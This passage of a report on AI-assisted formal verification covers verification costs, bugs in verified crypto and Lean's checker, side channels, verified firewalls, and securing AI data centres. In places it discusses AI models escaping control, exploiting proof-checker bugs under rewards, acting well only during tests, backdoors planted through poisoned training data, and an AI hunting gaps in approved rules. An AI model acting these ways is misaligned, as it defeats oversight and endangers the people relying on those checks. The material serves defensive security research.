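But someone also has to review the specification. Suppose that Linux's specification would be a third as long as its code, or about 13 million lines, and that an expert who costs $150 an hour can review five lines in that time. The review then costs $30 a line, or about $400 million in total. AI can help by explaining the specification and pointing out odd cases, but a person still has to understand it, so this cost should fall more slowly. Suppose it falls only fourfold while proofs become 100 times cheaper, and tenfold while they become 1,000 times cheaper:

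| Fall in proof cost | Proofs | Specification review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16 billion | $400 million | $16.4 billion |
| 100-fold | $160 million | $100 million | $260 million |
| 1,000-fold | $16 million | $40 million | $56 million |

In the last row, review makes up 71% of the bill, and making proofs cheaper still would hardly help. The total has fallen about 290-fold, even though proofs have become 1,000 times cheaper. (The $400 a line probably includes some work on specifications already, so the first row counts a little of it twice.)

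These totals could be much too low, because they are based on the assumption that a program twice as long costs twice as much to verify. The estimate of 128 million person-years for Linux is based on effort growing with the square of the length. If that is right, verifying Linux would cost about $26 trillion at $200,000 per person-year, and proofs 1,000 times cheaper would still cost $26 billion. Dividing a program into parts that people can verify separately avoids some of this growth, but Linux's designers did not design it for this.

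The totals could also be too high for what people need. Much of Linux is drivers for hardware that a given computer doesn't have, so the operator of a power station could pay to verify a much smaller system. Proving only that there are no memory errors would avoid most of the review, because one short specification covers all the code.

Nobody knows how large a saving to expect, either. The proofs would cost $4 billion with the fourfold saving achieved on the Move borrow checker, or about $2 million if the ratio in Cook's example carried over to software.

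### Can the proofs arrive before the attackers?

AI has already found flaws in OpenSSL and Linux and helped someone break into a water utility's office network, so for most existing software the proofs are late. They could still arrive before attackers can cause a catastrophe, but Irving's forecasts leave very little time. If people finish a proof about Linux at the end of 2027 and superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2029, operators will have a year or two at most to install the verified version.

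Attackers can also move faster than defenders with the same AI model. An attacker can use a new model the day it is released, while a team using it to write proofs has to agree on a specification, wait for the proofs, test the result and persuade people to install it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will make specifications and proofs cheaper, but that large projects will remain difficult and organisations slow to change for some time.

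However, developers can get some protection before a proof is finished, because trying to prove a program correct exposes bugs that they can fix straight away. The CPython agents produced their 418 bug reports with 84% of the work still to do.

Small libraries that many programs share are the best prospects for verification. AI can already prove useful properties of some of them, and their users can get the improved code in an ordinary update. A verified Linux might come in time for cloud companies, which replace their software often and have staff to do it. Even if AI can write a proof in an afternoon, a water utility that keeps its controllers for 15 years may have to wait until it next replaces them to get verified software.

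## How can software that has been proved correct still fail?

If the water utility installed verified software when it next replaced its controllers, attackers would look for whatever the proofs left out. Cryptography gives the best idea of what they might find, because verification is well advanced there and critics have examined the results closely.

### When the specification is wrong

libcrux is a cryptographic library from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified code. It includes ML-KEM, the quantum-resistant method that Microsoft is also verifying. Cryspen set out to prove that the library's core modules run safely and compute what their specifications require. In early February 2026, Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic code, reported several security bugs in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Replying for Cryspen, Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and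 limits of formal verification*, pointed out that parts of libcrux had no proofs, and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, describes two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM and one false statement in a proof.

The first error concerns rounding. ML-KEM shrinks numbers to save space and later expands them again. To expand a number x that takes up d bits, the official standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides and then dropping the fraction. If d is 4, the divisor is 16, so the program should add 8. The specification added 1,664, which is the right number for the shrinking step. For x = 0, this gives:

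- Standard: (0 × 3,329 + 8) ÷ 16 = 0.5, which becomes 0
- Specification: (0 × 3,329 + 1,664) ÷ 16 = 104

In the second error, the specification added two lists of numbers in different formats without first converting one of them.

The library's code was correct in both places, so proving that it matched these specifications should have been impossible, and no such proof existed. Cryspen's build system accepted that part of the library without checking it, although the documentation listed it as verified. The false statement, that certain numbers between 0 and 4,095 always fit in a single bit, was missed for a similar reason. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen re-verifies all the code before accepting a change, but Symbolic Software found nothing in the repository that ever turned on full checking for the slowest modules.

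The bugs that could hurt users were mostly in code without proofs. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes a bug that made libcrux produce different keys from the same input on different computers. It was in unverified code for processors that lack a particular instruction. In hpke-rs, a message counter had only 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages it would return to zero and reuse values that must never repeat. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in Signal.

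This record is embarrassing for anyone who advertises a whole library as formally verified, but fairly encouraging about proofs. Bhargavan also worked on HACL*, an older library with about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, the team found errors in the specifications twice, while users found bugs in the unverified code more often.

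Most of these errors are easy to remedy. Developers can run every proof after every change and publish a list of the parts that have no proof. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified library, but Amazon managed them better. Developers can also test the specification itself. Checking that 0 expands to 0 would have exposed the rounding error.

Some unverified code will probably remain even when AI writes the proofs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified a real library in 11.4 hours for $467, after people supplied specifications for its public functions. The proofs cover the general version of the code but not the versions tuned for particular processors.

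### Requirements that nobody wrote down

People could spot the errors in libcrux's specification by comparing it with the official ML-KEM standard. For an old program, there may be nothing to compare a specification with except the program itself. Suppose a controller waits 40 seconds before it restarts a pump. An engineer may have added the delay because a pressure surge once burst a pipe, or because of a slow sensor that the utility has since replaced. The code would look the same either way, and the only explanation might be in an old email.

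Even when emails and bug reports survive, they make a poor specification. People write them when something goes wrong, so they rarely describe what already works. They contradict one another, and people may overrule an earlier decision without mentioning it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives COBOL, a language still common in finance and government, as a hard case. Each vendor added its own features, and a 1990s attempt to define the language mathematically covered only 40% of it.

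AI can read a whole archive and draft a specification in minutes, but it can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. If it infers the specification from the code instead, it may mistake an old bug for a requirement, and a proof of correctness will then show that the software has the bug.

Translation into formal language can go wrong even when people know what they want. The blog Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right, but the theorem is about positive whole numbers, and Lean's natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the Lean version is false, and Lean would reject any attempt to prove it.

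A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it harder. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) presents a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. This made 3 + 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Six proof checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

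*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that no algorithm can always translate mathematical language faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any computational problem. The result concerns the worst case, so AI may still translate most specifications correctly. But someone reviewing the specification for a power station can't tell from a high average accuracy whether that specification was translated correctly.

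Reviewers can have two AI models write the specification separately and examine every difference. They can also compare the specification with years of operating records, or ask what the program would do if both sensors failed. These checks won't reveal a requirement that nobody thinks of. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of Markup, an Android tool from 2018 for cropping images. In 2023, researchers discovered that the part users had cropped out stayed in the file, so people who had cropped out a credit card number might have shared it anyway.

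### Bugs in the proof checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that a procedure that halves even numbers and replaces each odd number N with 3N + 1 always reaches 1. Kumar's disproof was a stunt that exploited a soundness bug. Lean accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the two checkers had unrelated bugs. nanoda's had already been fixed, but the proof passed a week-old version. Lean's developers released a fix for theirs an hour after receiving a bug report.

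AI helped find several other bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits a researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol with finding a soundness bug earlier in July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including those two, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five could defeat the method Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an outside checker. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a fault outside the kernel.

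Other tools have had similar problems. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 bugs in a proof checker for the Linux kernel, including failures to check some proof steps.

An engineer is very unlikely to trigger the Lean kernel bugs by mistake, because doing so requires bypassing Lean's ordinary way of entering a proof. But rewarding an AI model for every accepted proof creates an incentive to exploit these bugs.

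### A bet on whether experts would notice

In September 2026, two people who work with formal methods bet $256, payable to charity, on whether a false AI-written proof will fool experts. The one who expects this to happen wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof passes the recommended check, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement.

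The bettor who expects this to happen argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and that training with rewards consistently produces models that cheat. Models are also improving quickly, and people can struggle to see what code really does.

The other bettor, who programs Lean's internals, expects more soundness bugs and some cheating by models, but thinks inspection would probably expose the cheating. Experts can examine a Lean proof in many ways, and a fake that passes the checker tends to fail one of the other examinations. Cheating also requires unusual commands, which experts recognise. This bettor worries more about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof, since AI can now write 100 million lines.

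A wrong statement looks like the easier way for the first bettor to win. Xena describes the recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The bet concerns proofs that attract experts' attention. Few people will spend two days discussing a proof that a compression library doesn't crash, so software depends even more on the checker and the specification being correct.

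De Moura reports that Lean's developers have responded by including four extra checkers with Lean, and that a single command can run a proof through all of them. Two are Claude's con-leche and con-ron. Con-ron is a Rust translation of con-leche, with a proof that it follows the same method. A compiler bug would probably have to affect both Lean and Rust to make both checkers accept an invalid proof.

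Paulson doubts that extra checkers help much. In July, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and the checker nanoda had just missed one. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further kernel bugs that an OpenAI security model had helped find. So a second checker seems worthwhile, provided its developers write it independently. Another checker, lean4lean, had copied the faulty part of Lean's kernel and so had the same bug.

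Verified checkers also look promising. *Keel* describes a verified replacement for the Linux checker that avoids all 13 bugs and handled 64 million altered proofs without crashing. But none of these defences would catch the false version of Goldbach's conjecture.

### Compilers and hardware

Many proofs are about a mathematical model of a program, so a tool has to translate between the model and the code. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) examines hax, which translates Cryspen's Rust code into a language for proofs. The paper describes cases where the model and the program behave differently. In one, the model stops when a number becomes too large to store, but the finished program carries on with a wrong answer.

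Compilers and supporting code can introduce errors too. One of the two bugs that fuzzing found in the verified version of zlib was in Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs rely on while they run. Developers can avoid having to trust an ordinary compiler by using a verified one such as CompCert, or by proving the final machine code correct, as the seL4 team did. They still have to trust the processor and memory.

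In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory cells so often that electrical interference changes bits in a neighbouring row. A proof might show that only the operating system can write to a certain piece of memory, but it normally assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Error-correcting memory and extra refreshing make the attack harder, and operators can keep untrusted programs off machines that do critical work. But a verified program can't prevent every fault in the chip that runs it.

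Side channels can reveal secrets even when the hardware works as designed. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. It meets its specification, which is to accept the right password and reject all others. Guessing the whole password could take 26⁸ attempts, or about 209 billion. An attacker who can measure the program's running time precisely could find the letters in turn with at most 26 × 8 = 208 attempts.

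Programmers can keep a program's running time from revealing a secret by making the program take the same time whatever the secret is. Bhargavan warns that an optimizing compiler may remove this protection, and that Cryspen does not prove that its compiled code resists side channels.

Processors also create side channels. Böhme recounts that researchers proved seL4 keeps information confidential, but an attack called Spectre violated this guarantee a few years later. To save time, processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. Even when a processor discards a wrong guess, the work can leave small timing differences that reveal a secret. Böhme argues that to recover the guarantee, the seL4 team would have to specify every way secrets could affect timing, including through optimisations that chip designers have not yet invented. Running secret and untrusted work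 on separate machines closes many of these channels but requires more hardware.

### Ciphers that stop being hard to break

A verified cryptographic library can correctly implement a weak cipher. Julius Caesar is said to have encrypted messages by shifting each letter three places along the alphabet. A programmer could prove that a program does this correctly, but anyone could still read the messages by trying all 25 shifts.

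Proving that nobody can break a modern cipher is much harder, because the proof would have to rule out every possible attack, including ones nobody has thought of. Cryptographers usually prove that breaking a system would require solving some mathematical problem. They trust that the problem is hard, largely because many clever people have failed to solve it.

AI makes those past failures less reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography that AI had found in 2026. In a joint statement in December, they said they had restricted access to the findings, which they do not consider an immediate threat to the public. If a cipher were broken, a proof that a library implements it correctly would still be valid, but data encrypted with that cipher would no longer be secret.

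Designers can combine two ciphers that depend on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker has to break both. They can also make ciphers easy to replace, but a replacement doesn't protect messages an attacker has already recorded, or devices that nobody can update. And if a device uses the broken method to recognise genuine updates, an attacker might be able to send it fake ones.

### Stolen passwords, insiders and bad settings

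Correct login software lets in anyone with the right password, including a thief. If a utility's specification allows a senior engineer to open the floodgates, software proved to meet it will open them for a dishonest one too. Proofs about systems with many users may also assume that people follow the rules. Böhme notes that researchers proved Bitcoin's method of reaching agreement safe, although it doesn't prevent a malicious participant from voting more than once.

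Verified software can also fail because its settings are wrong. A verified firewall will let everyone in if someone gives it a rule that allows that. Setup mistakes happen in practice too. Anthropic's test machines were online because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

Physical security keys make stolen passwords much less useful, and a utility can require two people to approve a dangerous command. Automated tools can check settings, for example to confirm that no office computer can reach the pumps. But criminals can trick or bribe both people, and staff may switch off an inconvenient safeguard during an emergency and forget to switch it back on.

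### Does this undo the conditional argument?

These failures show that verified software doesn't guarantee safety, but the conditional argument never depended on such a guarantee. Verified software would guarantee safety if "verified" also meant having the right specification, reliable hardware, unbroken ciphers and careful staff, but preparing all that would be far harder than preparing proofs.

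The claim that verified software helps is much better supported. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, which proofs can remove. Suppose, as a simplification, that 70 out of 100 successful attacks depend on such errors. If proofs remove the errors and half of those 70 attackers find another way in, 35 attacks fail. If nine-tenths find another way in, only seven fail.

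People trying to cause a catastrophe would probably be more persistent than ordinary criminals, so the lower figure may be more accurate for them. The 25% reduction in the earlier example therefore looks optimistic, unless operators also close the other ways in.

Verification could make a disaster larger if it leads everyone to use the same library. An undiscovered mistake in the library's specification, or a break in its cipher, would then affect hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Operators can limit this risk by keeping manual controls and, for the most critical systems, a backup that uses different software.

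## Which catastrophic risks could verified software reduce?

Proofs can help prevent a catastrophe only if some step towards it depends on software breaking its specification. Attackers who want to black out a country usually need several such steps, whereas someone who spreads lies on social media may need none. Supporters of verified software want to use it in critical infrastructure and in the data centres where companies train and run AI models. They also want to require that AI-written code be verified before anyone runs it.

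### Hardening infrastructure

To cause a catastrophe through a power grid, attackers would have to get into the operator's office network, cross to the industrial controls, damage equipment or lock the operators out, and keep the power off until people died in large numbers. The Monterrey attacker got into a water utility's office network but failed to cross to the controls. Verified software could help most by blocking that crossing, because the software that guards it can be small and follow exact rules. It does little to shorten a blackout, because recovery depends on spare parts, repair crews and manual controls.

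ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has considered a formally verified firewall for this job. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, proposes it to secure power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for connections that once had dedicated wires. An operator could, for instance, put a small device at each end of a connection and have it discard every message that the other device didn't send. The old controller behind each device would need no new software.

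A first attempt at the specification might be

delivered(m) → sent(m)

or "if the firewall delivers message m, the device at the other end sent m". This looks right, but it allows an attacker to record a genuine command to open a valve and send it again the next day. The specification should also say that the firewall delivers each message at most once. Even then, the firewall would pass on a harmful command from someone who had taken over the computer that normally sends commands.

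Criminals who find one utility too hard to attack will probably try another. An AI that had escaped its developers' control might be more persistent, since it would need computers, money and electricity, and could get them by taking over other people's systems. Hardening those systems would make a takeover harder and slower, giving people more time to notice, though it wouldn't change the AI's goals. This is a reason to secure a power grid more than ordinary crime would justify.

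The benefits of verified software vary by industry. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that coding agents can help find ways to exploit live smart contracts worth millions of dollars. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. They suit verification well because they tend to be short and hard to change after release, but losing a few million dollars would not be a catastrophe. A failure of the main payment systems for several weeks would be much more serious. Communications networks matter partly because everyone else needs them to recover, including engineers trying to restart a power grid.

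Installation is the weakest step. Verified software protects nobody until an operator installs it, and the operator pays for this while much of the harm from a long blackout would fall on other people. Operators are also adding new risks. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. If a utility lets an AI model decide when to open its valves, a verified firewall will still let the model's mistaken commands through.

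### Securing the systems that train and run AI

To steal a model, a thief has to get into the developer's network, reach a machine that holds the weights, copy them out and run them on other computers. The thief can then remove the developer's safeguards. A model trying to escape would need to take many of the same steps, so the same defences work against both. A verified kernel could block other programs from accessing the weights, and verified network equipment could stop the weights from leaving the network.

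*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests proving that a machine, process or AI agent can't upload more than a set amount of data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and that a data centre can send out only 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights would take

1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days

even if the thief used the whole allowance. A million text answers of four kilobytes each come to only four gigabytes, so the data centre could still serve plenty of customers. But if 20 data centres hold the same model, a thief with access to all of them could take a different part from each and finish in five days. The developer would need a limit on the total as well.

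The same agenda proposes verified logging, which would guarantee that a system's logs are complete and unaltered. This would make it harder for an intruder, human or AI, to hide. But somebody still has to read the logs. OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access weeks before it linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in.

Other researchers are working on the software that answers users' queries. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project with collaborators at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university. It aims to build this software with machine-checked guarantees, because an outage could now affect businesses, governments and the public all at once. Another worry is that data might leak between customers, who often share a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

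One way to specify isolation is to require that Alice's answer stay the same whatever Bob asks. Researchers can prove this about the text of the answer, but if Bob's long query makes Alice wait, she may still learn something from the delay. Preventing this side channel could mean giving up some of the efficiency that made sharing attractive.

A June study by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute, examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' discussion page *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). The answer probably differs a great deal between components. Access controls, network gateways, kernels and cryptographic libraries are good candidates for verification. GPU drivers are much larger and depend on hardware whose inner workings outsiders often can't inspect. Researchers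 keep rewriting training code, so any proof about it would need constant repair.

A second RAND study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proposes a way to avoid some of these difficulties. It describes data centres built to protect trained models against the most capable governments. Their designers would leave out every unnecessary feature, divide the system into separate parts and use formal methods on the most important parts. Data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, would control the links between parts.

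RAND thinks proven technology is enough to build such data centres today. They would have limited connectivity and fixed software, and few people would be allowed inside. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they won't suit most other uses. Fixed software makes verification much easier because a proof can stay valid for years, but it would be a serious burden for a company that improves its service every week.

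Sabotage is harder to protect against. An attacker might teach a model to misbehave in response to a secret phrase by slipping examples into its training data. Verified software could guarantee that a data centre runs exactly the model its developer approved, but it couldn't show that the developer was right to approve it. If the harmful examples were mixed in with millions of ordinary web pages, every program involved in training could meet its specification and the resulting model could still be sabotaged.

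Model weights are most vulnerable to theft by people with legitimate access. Some researchers have to work with the weights, so even correct software will give them access. A company can require two people to approve each copy or give fewer people access, but both slow down research. Theft matters less if another developer has already published the weights of an equally dangerous model.

### Running AI-written code only with a proof

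After this year's escapes, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They want developers to keep models with hacking skills offline by default, and they want an international body to work out how to give such models more access safely. Keeping models offline is a good rule for tests, but much of what people want AI agents to do requires acting on real systems. One possible compromise is to let an agent run code only if it can prove that the code obeys a rule people have approved.

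This is an application of proof-carrying code, which the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. They wanted to let users run small programs inside an operating system's kernel, where a bad program can crash the whole machine. The machine's owner publishes a safety rule, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it follows the rule. The machine runs the program only after checking that the proof is valid and applies to that exact program. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will normally fail this check, and if it still passes, the altered program also follows the rule. A dishonest AI could submit any number of programs, but only those that followed the rule would run.

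Researchers have built parts of such a system. *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025) presents a prototype chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The user describes a program in ordinary language. The model writes a specification in Dafny, then translates it back so that the user can compare it with the request. Once Dafny accepts the model's program and proof, the system generates tests and converts the program into Python.

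The user never has to read any Dafny, which makes the chatbot much easier to use. But the model also writes the ordinary-language version, and a mistranslation, whether accidental or deliberate, could mislead the user. For anything dangerous, someone who can read the formal specification should check it.

Files provide a simple example of how the rule could work. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to free some disk space by deleting old logs, the records that programs keep of their own activity. The company approves this rule for every file f:

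deleted(f) → (f is in the log folder and f is more than 30 days old)

The agent might write a program that goes through the log folder, checks that each file is in that folder and more than 30 days old, and deletes the files that pass. The agent can prove that the program obeys the rule by showing that every deletion comes after both checks. If the program left out the age check, the proof would fail and the program would never run. A program that deleted nothing would pass, but it would be harmless. Rules about what a program must never do have this advantage over specifications of what it should achieve, because a program that obeys them without doing anything useful is usually still safe.

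The rule still has gaps. It allows the agent to delete month-old logs of its own behaviour, which investigators might need. It covers only deletion, so it doesn't stop the program from changing or copying files. The log folder might also contain a shortcut to another folder, and a careless formal description of the file system might classify files reached through the shortcut as logs. People can close each of these gaps once they think of it, but an AI that wanted to get around the rule would have good reason to look for one they had missed.

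The specification is therefore the part most likely to fail, and the AI must also not be able to change it. *AxDafny* (2026) checked AI-written code for changes to the specification and ran ordinary tests on the finished programs.

The most impressive recent evidence comes from the messaging app Signal. Proving its software correct was still a public challenge in June, but by 10 November Google DeepMind had proved important parts of it correct. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the machine code of Signal's main library. A person guided another agent in writing the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specifications. The theorems cover how two phones agree on secret keys and how they keep changing them. Among other things, they show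 that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages.

The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's behaviour that people have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. At the earlier invented rates of five lines and $150 an hour, a full review would take 5,200 hours and cost $780,000. This is affordable for software that protects so many people's messages, and other projects could reuse the description of the processor. A full review would be far too slow for an agent that does something new every few minutes, so people would have to approve general rules in advance and apply them to many programs.

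Chaudhuri and colleagues' work shows that requiring a proof for important software is no longer extremely expensive. But they verified code that Signal already had, so their work doesn't test whether an AI would try to get a harmful program past the checker.

Much of what an AI does isn't code, so proofs about its programs don't cover it. For example, it might give bad advice or persuade an employee to approve a weaker rule.

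### Why ARIA changed direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began with something close to this last idea. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes to do. Dalrymple was also the first-named author of the May 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI.

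The programme had planned a competition to fund a team that would develop AI systems able to use its verification tools. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, so ordinary commercial progress would probably supply many of the skills the team was meant to develop. By then Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. When ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't just stop, Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

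A year later, this looks like a good decision. Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries and DeepMind's work on Signal both came from companies that already had strong reasons to build better models. A public agency would have struggled to keep up with them.

The programme's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives another reason for the change, which is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. In practice this moves effort towards hardening infrastructure, which a country can do without waiting for every AI developer to accept the same rules.

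ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for training models into tools for formal verification. The money supports four kinds of work:

- **Theory:** a common mathematical language for describing systems that combine software, physical equipment, chance and AI.
- **Infrastructure:** databases and proof checkers that large numbers of AI agents can use at once.
- **Human review:** ways for people to write specifications, find hidden assumptions and follow work that moves much faster than they do.
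- **Institutions:** methods for deciding whose preferences a specification should reflect, and for letting a regulator trust a proof that a company supplies.

Ammann wants to go well beyond ordinary software and be able to certify a power grid that a neural network controls, even if nobody can write out a conventional proof. One approach uses a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of a system a score that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the score always falls by a large enough share as time passes, the system must approach the target, much as a ball with friction settles at the bottom of a bowl.

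Suppose a controller halves the error e in a grid's frequency every second, and let the score be V(e) = e². One second later the score is

V(e/2) = (e/2)² = e²/4

so it falls to a quarter each second and the error shrinks towards zero. A real grid has thousands of interacting parts, and finding a suitable score can be extremely hard. An AI can do the searching, while a small, trusted program checks the answer. That check still relies on the model of the grid, which may leave out a storm or a broken sensor.

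The programme also pays for applications, starting with cybersecurity. A planned call for cybersecurity projects was worth £20 million, according to a job notice quoted by Dougherty, who writes a newsletter about formal methods and AI safety. Keystone received its money through such a call in 2026. ARIA hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme ends in late 2027, which leaves little time to get anything into a working power station.

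ARIA describes the appeal of this approach in its call for cybersecurity projects: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Ammann is a little more cautious and acknowledges that how much AI can help people still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. An AI that drafts specifications, explains them and suggests which ones need attention has a lot of influence over what people approve, even if a proof checker examines every line of its code.

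### How far each approach reaches

Verified software could do little to reduce the risks of engineered pandemics and mass persuasion. It could improve security enough to stop a terrorist from stealing an AI model with advanced biology capabilities and removing its safeguards. A company that makes DNA to order could also use verified software to ensure that it checks every order against a list of dangerous sequences. But scientists would still have to know which sequences belong on the list, and a terrorist could look for a supplier that doesn't check.

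Verified software could reduce some risks from persuasion by making it harder to hijack an emergency broadcast or a president's account, but it can't stop people from believing a false message sent through a system that works as designed.

The ratings below are rough judgements about how much each approach could reduce the risk if people actually used it:

| Risk | Hardening infrastructure | Securing AI systems | Requiring proofs for AI-written code |
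|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Large for systems that get verified software, small for those that rely on old controllers or weak passwords | Moderate: keeps the best hacking models from thieves | Moderate: puts fewer flaws into new software |
| Theft of model weights | Small | Large against hackers, small against insiders | Small: stops an AI's own programs from copying weights if the rule forbids it |
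| Loss of control | Moderate: makes a takeover slower and more expensive | Moderate: makes escape and tampering harder | Moderate while people can write good rules, small against an AI that finds their gaps |
| Engineered pandemics | Small: helps hospitals and communications keep working | Small to moderate: protects safeguards on dangerous models | Very small |
| Mass persuasion | Small: prevents some hijacked broadcasts and accounts | Small: protects safeguards against misuse | Almost none |

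## Why do critics say verification cannot prevent an AI catastrophe?

Most of the harm from an engineered pandemic or a persuasion campaign happens outside a computer, so some researchers want proofs about how an AI affects the world as well as proofs about code. Critics of verification mostly object to the proofs about the world, and several of them like the idea of verifying code.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the ambitious plan. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. The plan requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world, and a safety specification, which describes the effects people will accept. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, and outsiders can audit that proof.

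The central idea fits on one line:

Pr(harm | a, W) ≤ ε

Here a is an action the AI proposes, W is the world model and ε (epsilon) is the largest risk that society will accept. The line means "if W is right, the chance that a causes harm is at most ε". Suppose an AI that runs a dam proposes to open a floodgate. If ε is one in a million, the verifier would have to show, from a model of the river, the gate and the town downstream, that the chance of flooding the town is at most one in a million.

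Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because tests can miss problems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A driverless car might cover a million miles safely and then become more dangerous because other drivers have learned to push in front of it. An AI might also recognise a test and behave well only until the test ends. As a hopeful comparison, they cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

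Tegmark and Omohundro had asked for even more in 2023. Besides proofs for DNA machines and drones, they imagined planes that could not be flown into buildings and social media that requires proof that a user is human. They wrote that provably safe systems could counteract every risk in a survey that covers bioterrorism, automated warfare and power-seeking AI. Critics attack this claim that proof would be sufficient.

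### Proofs about neural networks

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He objects that a model's weights are "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small model has a few billion, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round their arithmetic, so a proof that treats the weights as exact numbers may not apply to the model people run.

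In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how well networks perform when they are small enough to reverse-engineer. They trained 151 simple transformers (the type of network behind most chatbots) to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

One network has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can establish its accuracy by trying them all, using roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Nobody could do the same for a chatbot. If its vocabulary had 100,000 pieces of words, there would be 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-piece questions.

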